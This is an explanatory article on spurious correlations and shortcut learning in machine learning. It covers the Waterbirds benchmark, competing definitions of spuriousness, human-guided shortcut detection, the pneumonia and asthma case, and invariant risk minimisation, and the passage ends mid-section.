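# Whether a Feature Is Spurious or Relevant, and What Knowledge the Judgement Requires

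## What features, shortcuts and spurious correlations are

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer but that the people building a model do not want the model to use. In the stock example, a model must classify pictures of birds as "waterbird" or "landbird". Nearly all the waterbirds in its training pictures are on water and nearly all the landbirds are on land, so the model can do very well by using the scenery and ignoring the bird. A model that does this will label a duck on grass a landbird.

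Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset behind this example, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. To control the scenery, they cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans, puffins and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are two kinds of forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds with each label appear on the matching background. In the test set, the pictures held back to evaluate the finished model, only half do.

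Researchers use "group" to mean the examples that share a label and a background. The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making models rely less on shortcuts.

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures | Does the background give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | Yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | No |
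| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | Yes |
| All | 4,795 | 5,794 | 95% of training, 50% of test |

The last row is calculated for a rule that answers "waterbird" whenever the picture shows water and "landbird" otherwise. This rule is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures. On the test set it does no better than chance, and it is wrong on every picture in the two mismatched groups. A developer who tested only on pictures with the same mix as the training set would see 95% accuracy and might be satisfied.

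Real models fall somewhere between that rule and a classifier that recognises the birds themselves. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network and measured 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the group where it did worst, a figure known as worst-group accuracy. (Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it is roughly what the developer would see.) Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, repeated the exercise and got 93.6% on the unmodified test set and 74.9% on the worst group. When they removed the 240 mismatched pictures from training, accuracy dropped to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst group. Even that model had learned something about birds, since the background rule would have scored 50% overall and zero on the worst group.

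A blunter check is to hide the bird. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), researchers took a model already trained on Waterbirds and painted over whatever their system had marked as foreground in 1,000 test pictures. The model was still right on 90.6% and 97.3% of the two groups where bird and background matched, but on only 30.3% and 34.5% of the two where they didn't. If no trace of the bird had remained, the model should have given the same answers for the same kind of background, whichever bird had been there. The figures don't fit that, so some information about the bird, perhaps its outline, probably remained. Even so, the model clearly relied heavily on the background.

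Backgrounds can also predict the object in photographs that were not pasted together. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that models trained only on the backgrounds of object photographs reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 image models on background-only images, and all of them beat chance. Roder and Schweighofer gave the Waterbirds test to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 general-purpose model that takes both images and text, and told it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst of the four groups, though such a gap can have causes other than the background, such as a difference between how the model and the dataset define a waterbird.

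### How training picks features

A feature is any property of an input that a model could use to predict the label: a beak, a webbed foot, the lake behind. Nobody hands the model a list of them. An image classifier is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, a program feeds in a picture, compares the model's answer with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. It then nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more pictures, over and over. The goal is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

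(1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th picture, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. The expression has no term for beaks or water, so two adjustments that lower the average loss by the same amount count equally, even if one does so by using the beak and the other by using the water.

Ease of learning usually determines which feature the model relies on. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained this way will favour a strongly correlated background if the background is also simpler to learn. It often is, because a lake fills most of the frame and looks much the same from one picture to the next, while a bird is small and can appear in any pose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) adds noise as a second cause. If the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, the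 spurious ones can be better predictors within the data at hand.

The background rule misclassifies all 240 mismatched pictures, so a model can't drive its loss to zero with that rule alone. But a large network can memorise the exceptions instead of learning about birds. The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this explanation well. Their network was right on 100% of the training pictures in every group but only 60.0% of the worst group at test time. When they penalised large parameter values heavily, which makes memorising harder, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training pictures and 21.3% on the test set. After a single pass through the data, it was 6.7%, while average accuracy was 93.8%. A pure background rule would score zero and 95% on the same measures, so the network seems to have learned the scenery first. Misclassifying waterbirds in forests adds little to the average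 loss that training minimises, because those 56 pictures make up only about 1% of the training data.

In some datasets, a shortcut fits every training example, leaving no exceptions to memorise. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. Shape, the number of white pixels and location were therefore each enough to classify the training set. People use shape, but the network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons around. The average training loss could not reveal this problem, because the location rule worked for every training image.

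### Relevant features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

Researchers had long used "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face) for much the same trouble, and rarely with exact meanings. Steinmann and colleagues set out to fix the terms. In their scheme a task maps a set of input features to a target, which in a classification task is the label. Some of the input features are relevant, meaning that they serve to solve the task in the intended way. Write F for the input features and R for the relevant ones among them. Then:

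- a correlation between the label and a feature f is spurious if f belongs to F but not to R;
- a shortcut is a model's use of a spurious correlation as the basis for its decisions.

Whether a correlation is spurious does not depend on its strength. Steinmann and colleagues argue this against Ye and colleagues, whose formal definition requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. If every waterbird in a dataset were on water and every landbird on land, the background would predict the label perfectly, but its correlation with the label would still be spurious. A spurious correlation can also exist in a dataset without any model relying on it. A model relies on a feature to the degree that its output changes when the feature changes.

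The definition does not say how to decide which features belong in R, the relevant set. Steinmann and colleagues take this set as given, which causes no difficulty for Waterbirds because everyone already agrees that the beak belongs in it and the lake does not. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, observe that the dataset simply assumes the background is irrelevant, and that papers that define spuriousness through relevance tend to leave "relevant" undefined. For a new task with a thousand candidate features and no such agreement, somebody would have to draw up R by other means before applying the definition.

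Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two sources of spurious correlations, and the source affects what people can do about them. A *world-induced* correlation exists before anyone collects data. Waterbirds spend more of their time near water, so even a representative sample of birds would show the correlation. A *sampling-induced* correlation comes from how people gathered the examples. Suppose one photographer took and signed all the waterbird pictures, and nobody signed the landbird pictures. The signature would then predict the label, though nothing in nature connects them.

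A well-known medical case belongs mostly to the sampling kind. Researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Pooling the hospitals had created the correlation. Better collection can in principle remove a correlation of this sort. It cannot do the same for the ducks, and a larger fair sample would only document their fondness for water more thoroughly. (Waterbirds, the dataset, is an odd hybrid: its makers chose the 95% themselves, in imitation of a correlation that exists outdoors.)

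### The older statistical meaning

Statisticians used the word "spurious" before machine learning did, and with a different meaning. They call a correlation between two things spurious if neither causes the other, whether it is a coincidence or a third thing causes both. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase drives the tides and also sets how bright the nights are, so tidal range and night-time brightness rise and fall together. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. But it is also stable, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night.

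The two meanings agree in the bird task, but they need not agree in every case. Steinmann and colleagues sketch a causal reading in which a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Habitat and label then share a cause, as tide and moonlight do, and neither causes the other. Whether the correlation between tide and moonlight is spurious in the statistical sense depends only on how the moon works. Judging it under the definition by Steinmann and colleagues would require knowing what the tide predictor was for and whether its makers minded a rule based on brightness.

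Ye and colleagues follow a third common usage and call features spurious because their correlations with the label "tend to change" when the distribution of real-world data shifts. A later survey from an overlapping team, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2026), keeps that wording. By this standard, the correlation between the tide and the moonlight is not spurious, because it holds month after month. So the same correlation can be spurious to a statistician, acceptable to someone who cares about stability, and undecided for someone who asks about the task. Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine-learning papers explained what was wrong with a correlation. The largest group, 126 papers, based the explanation on whether the correlation would hold on new data, and only 12 based it on causation.

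### What a verdict may require

A verdict is the decision that a given feature is spurious or relevant for a given task. People usually reach a verdict using outside knowledge, meaning information that is not in the training examples or their labels. In the bird task, they do this so quickly that it is easy to miss. It helps to distinguish three kinds of outside knowledge, because different people have them.

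Commonsense knowledge is knowledge that most adults share. They know that a landbird does not turn into a waterbird when it flies over a lake, and that a cow on a beach is still a cow. No one needs training in biology to judge that the lake is irrelevant to which kind of bird it is.

Far fewer people can make the judgement when it requires domain knowledge. To judge whether a patch on an X-ray is a sign of disease or a trace of how the technician took the picture, one has to know what diseased lungs look like and how radiology departments work. Steinmann and colleagues consider it difficult to tell spurious from relevant features without such knowledge. They describe a study of COVID-19 detectors in which radiologists looked at maps of where the model was attending and identified arrows, side markers and image borders as spurious. Even the Waterbirds dataset required some expertise to label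 correctly. *MaskTune* (2022) found that some of its landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because their species names resembled those of waterbirds, and released a corrected version.

The remaining kind of knowledge is what the model is for, which neither common sense nor expertise in birds provides. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), researchers trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to ignore backgrounds, and its accuracy on landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset rose from 76% to 94%. They would not recommend this for a self-driving car, where an object's surroundings help to identify it. A red octagon in a traffic scene is a stop sign, but elsewhere it may not be. Even someone who knew every fact about octagons and streets would still need to know what the system is for before judging whether the background is spurious or relevant.

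Researchers disagree about how to determine whether a feature is spurious, and they hold four main views. The first is that the training data are not enough and outside knowledge is needed, so many supporters of this view think a human must make the judgement. The second is that spurious features can be identified statistically, for example by correlations that vary from one data source to another, so an algorithm can find them without knowing what they mean. The third is that no feature is spurious in itself, because whether it is spurious depends on the model's purpose. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the beak spurious. The fourth and most recent view is that large language models have learned enough about the world from text to supply the knowledge that the training data lack.

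## The view that only knowledge from outside the data can decide

On this view, nobody can tell whether a feature is spurious by studying the training examples and labels alone, however closely. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, state it more directly than most. They call human intervention "inevitable" when machine learning searches for shortcuts. (They use "shortcut" for the feature itself rather than for a model's use of it.) Their reasoning can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

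1. A model learns the relation between inputs and labels from statistics alone.
2. Judging whether a correlation is valid or spurious may take prior knowledge of the real world.
3. Unlike people, models have hardly any such knowledge beyond their dataset and their task.
4. Therefore a person has to give the verdict.

The argument has a gap because Müller and colleagues write only that prior knowledge "may be necessary". If it is necessary only sometimes, a machine could handle the remaining cases.

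A stronger version of the argument uses a thought experiment. Imagine two collections of lemon photographs. In one, 90% of the bad lemons and 10% of the good ones have brown patches. In the other, the lemons have no patches, but the photographer took 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones from close up. If a program receives only a column of ones and zeros for the feature and another for the label, it cannot distinguish the two collections. Yet the patches are relevant to the quality of a lemon and the camera distance is not. The statistics are the same, so the judgement must depend on what the feature column stands for. Real datasets contain more than two columns, and supporters of statistical methods hope to find the difference in the others.

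### A system that leaves the verdict to a person

Müller and colleagues built a system in which a program finds the features that correlate with the label and a person decides which of them are spurious.

The program is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks that learn together. The encoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to redraw the picture from that list. Each picture in these experiments was 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, which makes 49,152 numbers, and the encoder had to reduce them to 32, or to 10 for one small dataset. Each place in the list is a "latent dimension". The labels play no part at this stage. For a picture x and its list z, training maximises

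log p(x | z) − β · D( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term is high when the decoder redraws the picture well. In the second, q(z | x) is the encoder's output, a bell curve for each dimension rather than an exact number. D measures how far these curves are from N(0, I), a set of independent standard bell curves, and β sets the penalty for that distance. A β above 1 limits how much information the list can carry, which encourages the network to store separate properties, such as brightness and orientation, in separate dimensions.

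Next, the program brings in the labels and gives every dimension two scores. One score compares the values that the dimension takes in each class. If one thinks of the values for each class as a heap of sand, the distance between two classes is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other (the Wasserstein distance), and the score is the largest such distance between any two classes. For the other score, the researchers train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and add up the sizes of the weights that it places on the dimension:

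pred(zⱼ) = Σ |θⱼ꜀|, summed over the classes c

Here θⱼ꜀ is the weight that connects dimension j to class c. A high score on either measure shows that a dimension is associated with the label, which Müller and colleagues describe as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shortcut.

The person starts with the top-ranked dimensions. For each one, the program takes a picture, varies that dimension from its lowest value in the dataset to its highest while holding the others fixed, and has the decoder draw the results. The person sees a strip of pictures in which, ideally, one thing changes. They can check their impression against the real photographs with the most extreme values for that dimension. Then they decide whether what changes is a valid feature or a spurious one.

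The team ran the system on five image datasets and one dataset of speech recordings, which they had converted into images. The table shows where the dimension with the spurious feature ranked on each score.

| Dataset | What the model must tell apart | Spurious feature | Rank by distance between classes | Rank by classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds and landbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
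| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| CelebA | Blond and dark hair | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Good lemons, bad lemons, no lemon | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| COVID-19 | X-rays with and without COVID-19 | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| ASVspoof | Genuine and faked speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

The spurious feature was always among the top three dimensions, so Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to review only those three. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Researchers already knew about five of the six spurious features, and Müller and colleagues chose the cutoff of three using the same six datasets they cite to support it. They also report no test of whether different judges would agree or how often judges would reject a relevant feature.

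The team acknowledges that the autoencoder also has a weakness. It separates properties cleanly only if they vary independently, and spuriously correlated properties do not vary independently.

### Lemons and lungs

The lemon dataset, which contains 2,533 photographs, is the only one where the team believes it found something new. When the program varied the dimension with the greatest distance between classes, the lemon grew or shrank in the frame. Close-ups were associated with bad lemons and distant shots with good ones. Judging this feature spurious takes only common sense, because the camera's distance does not affect the lemon's quality.

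The team also tried heatmaps, a common tool that highlights the parts of a picture that a classifier responds to. For bad lemons, the heatmaps marked brown patches, a sensible thing to look at. For good ones, they largely marked the background, which hints at the problem. But on the celebrity photographs, they marked hair, foreheads and eyes. Nothing in them suggested that gender went with hair colour, so a person relying on the heatmaps would not have known to judge whether gender was a spurious feature.

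Judging the X-ray case requires more knowledge. In the dimension that best separated the classes, patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner, while the others appeared further away, with black strips above and below the chest. The appearance of the lungs changed along with the position, because the autoencoder had mixed the two in a single dimension. Anyone can see the chest move, but to know that this movement is spurious, it helps to know the dataset's history, which isn't visible in any of its 112,528 images. The X-rays with COVID-19 came from one public collection and those without it from another, so differences in how the two were made would correlate with the label. Deciding whether the change in the lungs is a sign of disease requires a radiologist's knowledge.

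### Asking people what the data left out

People can also contribute before training. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, asked them to guess at causes that the dataset does not record. In their motivating example, obesity generally predicts heart disease, but smokers tend to be less obese and to have more heart disease. A model trained on the general population could therefore do badly in a clinic full of former smokers. If the records don't mention smoking, an algorithm has no column to check, but a person who reads about an underweight patient with heart disease may well suspect smoking.

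Write x for the recorded features, y for the label and c for the missing cause. Annotators see x and y and describe in their own words what else might explain the label. Software then turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss ℓ, Srivastava and colleagues look for the parameters θ that solve

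min over θ of max over Q of E₍ₓ,꜀₎∼Q [ E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) | x, c ] ]

Here E is an average, and Q is any subpopulation that makes up more than a chosen share α of the training data. The method finds the subpopulation on which each model does worst, then picks the model whose worst result is best. A subpopulation may contain any mix of x and c, such as far more smokers than usual, but the chance of each label, given x and c, must stay the same as in training. Without that restriction, the worst subpopulation would just be the examples that the model gets wrong, and preparing for it would be pointless. The finished model uses only x, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

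The team tested this on images of handwritten digits. In training, each of 4,000 images had a 10% chance of being upside down and a 10% chance of being partly covered. At test time, every digit was upside down. Annotators saw each training image with its label and said how the image had been transformed. The label helped because an image that looks like a 9 but is labelled 6 is probably upside down. Ordinary training reached 43% accuracy and the new method 48%. The new method reached 52% when it used the true transformations instead of the annotators' guesses. When the researchers shuffled the annotations among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from what the annotators had written.

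The other test used real records of police stops in New York. The model had to predict whether a stop led to an arrest from the officers' stated reasons, such as "furtive movements". In the training data, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, while all the test stops were in Brooklyn. The annotators didn't know that the missing cause was location, and wrote about drug dealing or about racism by whoever had called the police. With their annotations, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, almost half of the improvement that the true locations gave.

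That gain is small, and it is unclear how much the annotators knew about Brooklyn. When the team predicted the borough from the recorded features alone, accuracy was 61.3%, and adding the words of the annotations raised it to 64.8%. But adding the arrest label instead raised it to 65.9%, and the annotators had seen that label. Some of what they seemed to contribute about location may therefore have come from the label rather than from their knowledge of the world. The digit experiment is better evidence for the view, although its question told the annotators to look for a transformation.

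### When common sense raises the alarm but cannot explain it

Sometimes only specialists know the missing cause. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models was a set of readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

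The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced the pattern. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

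Common sense is enough to question the rule, even without a medical background, according to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the AAAS, an American scientific society. But the researchers had to ask doctors before they understood the rule. With common sense alone, they might have dismissed the pattern as a fluke or a data error, and then they would not have known to look for others like it.

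Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, and a person can inspect each contribution as a graph. The model again gave lower risks to patients with asthma. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the team suspected the same explanation but left it for further investigation. None of the 46 features records the treatment a patient received in hospital. In the terms of Srivastava and colleagues, intensive care is an unmeasured cause, and a doctor would be far more likely to name it than an annotator hired online.

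Asthma is also a harder case than the lake behind the bird. Doctors consider it a serious risk factor for patients with pneumonia, so it seems relevant, but in the data it appears to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting its contribution or redrawing the graph by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it would wrongly treat asthmatics as average patients. Redrawing it requires someone to choose how much asthma raises the risk, which can't be estimated from these records. Caruana points out that collecting the data needed to estimate it would be unethical because it would require withholding care from asthmatics.

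The purpose of the model matters too. Caruana (2022) considers a pneumonia model of this kind good for health insurers as it stands, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the asthma pattern helps predict that.

The project also had a neural network, which was more accurate than the rules. On one dataset it scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove that pattern. They still decided not to try the network on patients, because they could not see what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received more aggressive treatment, in which case the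 network might have recommended sending them home. The doctors could apply their knowledge only to patterns that someone could show them.

### A feature that looked like background

Outside knowledge can also justify keeping a feature that seems incidental. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used 3,652 cases to develop a system that predicts from microscope slides which patients will die of bowel cancer. They trained it on survival data without specifying which signs of danger to use. To find out what it had learned, they used a second model to sort small patches of the slides into 200 clusters of similar appearance. One cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest scored 0.97. Its patches showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat.

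To a layperson, the fat could seem incidental, like the lake in the bird pictures. A pathologist might think first of how deep the tumour had grown, since a tumour that has passed through the bowel wall reaches the fat outside it. Doctors already record that depth, but Wulczyn and colleagues found that the feature still predicted survival among patients in the same depth category, so depth could not be the whole explanation. They proposed several other explanations, including obesity, a harmful effect of fat cells on the tumour, and an irregular pattern of growth at the tumour's edge, but could not settle on one.

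Recognising the feature took little expertise, but interpreting it was difficult. Three non-pathologists identified it in 200 patches with 90% to 95.5% accuracy, and two pathologists scored 87% and 90.5%.

Other pathologists had meanwhile described a similar feature without machine help. They looked for direct contact between tumour cells and fat, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two features. Direct contact appeared in 117 of 175 patches with the machine's feature and in none of the 125 patches without it. Among tumours that lacked direct contact, the machine's feature did not significantly predict worse outcomes. This suggests that the contact is what matters, though with only 138 such tumours the study could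 have missed a modest effect. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome*, supports the link between direct contact and survival, but every study in it was retrospective. The machine's feature is therefore probably relevant, a conclusion that took domain knowledge and several years of work to reach.

A much more doubtful cluster, also among the ten that best accounted for the system's scores, consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly containing slow-growing types of tumour, and was associated with low risk. The type of tumour could well affect survival, while blur is a fault in the image. In a later group of patients, neither this cluster nor one showing moderately abnormal tumour still had a statistically significant association with the scores, so a check for stability would not have distinguished the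 two.

The cancer case also shows that the knowledge people bring can mislead. In *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), Han, Choe and colleagues recorded where people clicked while labelling photographs, and trained models to predict those positions along with the labels. About 83% of the clicks they could check fell on the object, and the extra training made models less dependent on backgrounds. The method relies on the commonsense assumption that the object is relevant and its surroundings are not. If people had clicked on the tumours in the cancer slides, the same method might have taught the system to ignore the fat.

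### Which models lacked the knowledge

The premise that models have hardly any knowledge of the world comes from a particular period and concerns models with narrow training. The pneumonia models of the 1990s learned from tables of patient records. Srivastava and colleagues, writing in 2020, trained simple classifiers on a few thousand examples. Müller and colleagues wrote in 2023, when large language models already existed, but their claim is about models that learn one task from one dataset. Their own encoder had slightly broader training, since it started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That training would have helped it detect shapes and textures, but could hardly have included the reasons hospitals send asthmatics to intensive care.

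The argument therefore combines two claims, and the first could be true even if the second is false. The first is that the judgement requires outside knowledge, which the computer scientist Jacob Eisenstein has also argued for language data. The second is that only people have this knowledge. Those who propose language models as judges expect a model to be able to learn from medical texts how hospitals treat asthmatics. If a model did, that would undermine only the second claim, because the judgement about asthma would still depend on a fact missing from the patient records.

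## The view that statistical patterns can identify spurious features

Supporters of statistical methods argue that the judgement doesn't require outside knowledge. They agree that the strength of a correlation can't separate relevant features from spurious ones, because brown patches and camera distance could predict bad lemons equally well, but they expect other patterns in the data to do so. Suppose two photographers took the lemon pictures, and the dataset records who took each one. If brown patches predict bad lemons equally well for both photographers, while camera distance predicts them for only one, an algorithm could discard camera distance without any outside knowledge about lemons.

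Under the instability criterion, a feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes from one source of data to another. Other researchers use ease of learning, and suspect the features a model learns first. A third criterion, specific to language, treats any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious.

### Instability

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) begin with photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network trained on these photographs may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They call a correlation spurious when people do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. To find such correlations, they keep the training data divided by environment, which is a source or condition of collection such as a country, hospital or year. In one country, 80% of the cow pictures might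 show green pasture, and in another 90%. Grass predicts cows in both countries, but to different degrees, while cows have the same shape everywhere.

Developers often discard information about how data were collected. MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, comes from an older collection in which different people wrote under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the images so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers, but this also hid which patterns held for every writer.

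A small example shows what an algorithm can look for. Here the label Y is a number, X₁ is one of its causes and X₂ is one of its effects:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ multiplies X₁ by 1 in both, while the best prediction from X₂ multiplies X₂ by 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. This small change is enough to show that X₂ is unstable, even though X₂ predicts Y far better in both environments, with an average squared error of about 1, compared with 10 or 20 for X₁. Giving up that accuracy makes sense only if X₂ might behave differently later. For example, if a faulty sensor started reporting a million for every value of X₂, predictions from X₁ would be as good as before.

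Photographs consist of pixels rather than named columns, so the algorithm has to find the features too. It learns a representation Φ, a function that turns each input x into a description, and looks for one that satisfies the invariance condition:

P(y | Φ(x) = h) is the same in every environment, for every description h

In other words, for someone who knows the description, learning which environment the picture came from would not change the odds of each label. A description that says only "green background" fails if green pictures are more likely to show cows in one country than in the other. (Arjovsky and colleagues require only the average label to match, which amounts to the same thing when the labels are 0 and 1.)

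Their method, invariant risk minimisation, combines this condition with the usual goal of a low loss. Write Rₑ for the average loss in environment e and w for the classifier that turns a description into an answer. The method looks for

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier for Φ in each environment separately

If the description includes the grass, the best weight to put on it will differ between countries, so no single w can be best in both. Solving this exactly is hard, because checking a candidate Φ means solving another minimisation problem for every environment. The practical version replaces the requirement with a penalty:

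min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the slope ∇ taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. The slope is how fast the loss in an environment changes with a small change in w. Suppose a model puts too much weight on grass for one country and too little for the other. Lowering w would reduce the loss in the first country and raising it would reduce the loss in the second, so both slopes differ from zero and the model incurs a penalty. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

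The team tested the method on coloured digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% on the test. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.5% and 73.0% of a network that saw only grey images. In training, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so an algorithm that ranked features by the strength of their correlation would have wrongly kept colour.

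### Who chooses the environments

The method needs environments across which the spurious correlations vary in strength but the stable ones do not. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting a dataset randomly in two does not provide this, because every correlation will be about equally strong in both halves. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can be worse, since it may create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable ones. Someone therefore has to choose a sensible split. In the digit experiment, the researchers already knew that colour was the spurious feature and deliberately varied it.

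Later work has not removed this dependence. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the method to text classification and constructs the environments by deliberately varying the strength of the spurious correlations. Cheng (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, applies the idea to training models on worked reasoning. Reasoning datasets do not come grouped by logical structure, so Cheng constructs sets of problems that share one. Some methods for data in the form of networks, such as molecules, infer the environments by clustering similar examples. But *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that the clusters may not match any real difference in how the data arose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do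 not vary the right factors.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the method needs. In their mathematical model, each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. (They avoid the word "spurious", because the label may cause the environmental features, and then a statistician would not call the correlation spurious.) They assume unlimited data from each of E environments, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a failure. When the features combine linearly, they prove that:

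- if E > d, the method finds the predictor that uses only the invariant features;
- if E ≤ d, the method's solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses nothing else can have a lower training loss than the correct one.

The coloured digits are an easy case by this count because they have two training environments and one environmental feature. Medical scans from ten hospitals that differ in fifty independent ways would be harder. Arjovsky and colleagues had also derived a guarantee that required many environments, although they found that two were often enough in practice.

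For features that combine in more complicated ways, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a solution can come close to satisfying the practical version of the method and still get nearly everything wrong when the environmental correlations reverse. On the training environments, this solution is almost indistinguishable from the correct predictor. A good score on the method's objective therefore does not guarantee success, though the proof does not show that training would arrive at this solution.

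Another problem is that some unwanted correlations are stable, so adding more environments would not reveal them. If every hospital gives asthmatics with pneumonia the same intensive treatment, their lower death rate will appear in every hospital's records, and asthma would count as a reliable signal under the instability criterion.

### Training compared with deployment

All the environments above come from the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) instead compare training with deployment, the conditions in which people use the finished model. They divide the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, so the spurious feature and the label are dependent given the core feature. During deployment, the spurious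 feature carries no such information, so they are independent given the core feature.

Taken strictly, this definition excludes cases in which the core feature determines the label by itself. In Waterbirds, the species determines the label, so the background adds no information for someone who can identify the bird, even in the training pictures. The colour of the digits fits the definition better, since a quarter of the labels do not match the shape and the colour helps to predict which ones.

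Tanaka and colleagues apply the definition to programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Different programs suit different functions, so the researchers trained a model to predict which of two programs would do better on a given function. The model's input was 59 features summarising a sample of points and their heights. Both programs use only the order of the heights, not the size of the differences between them.

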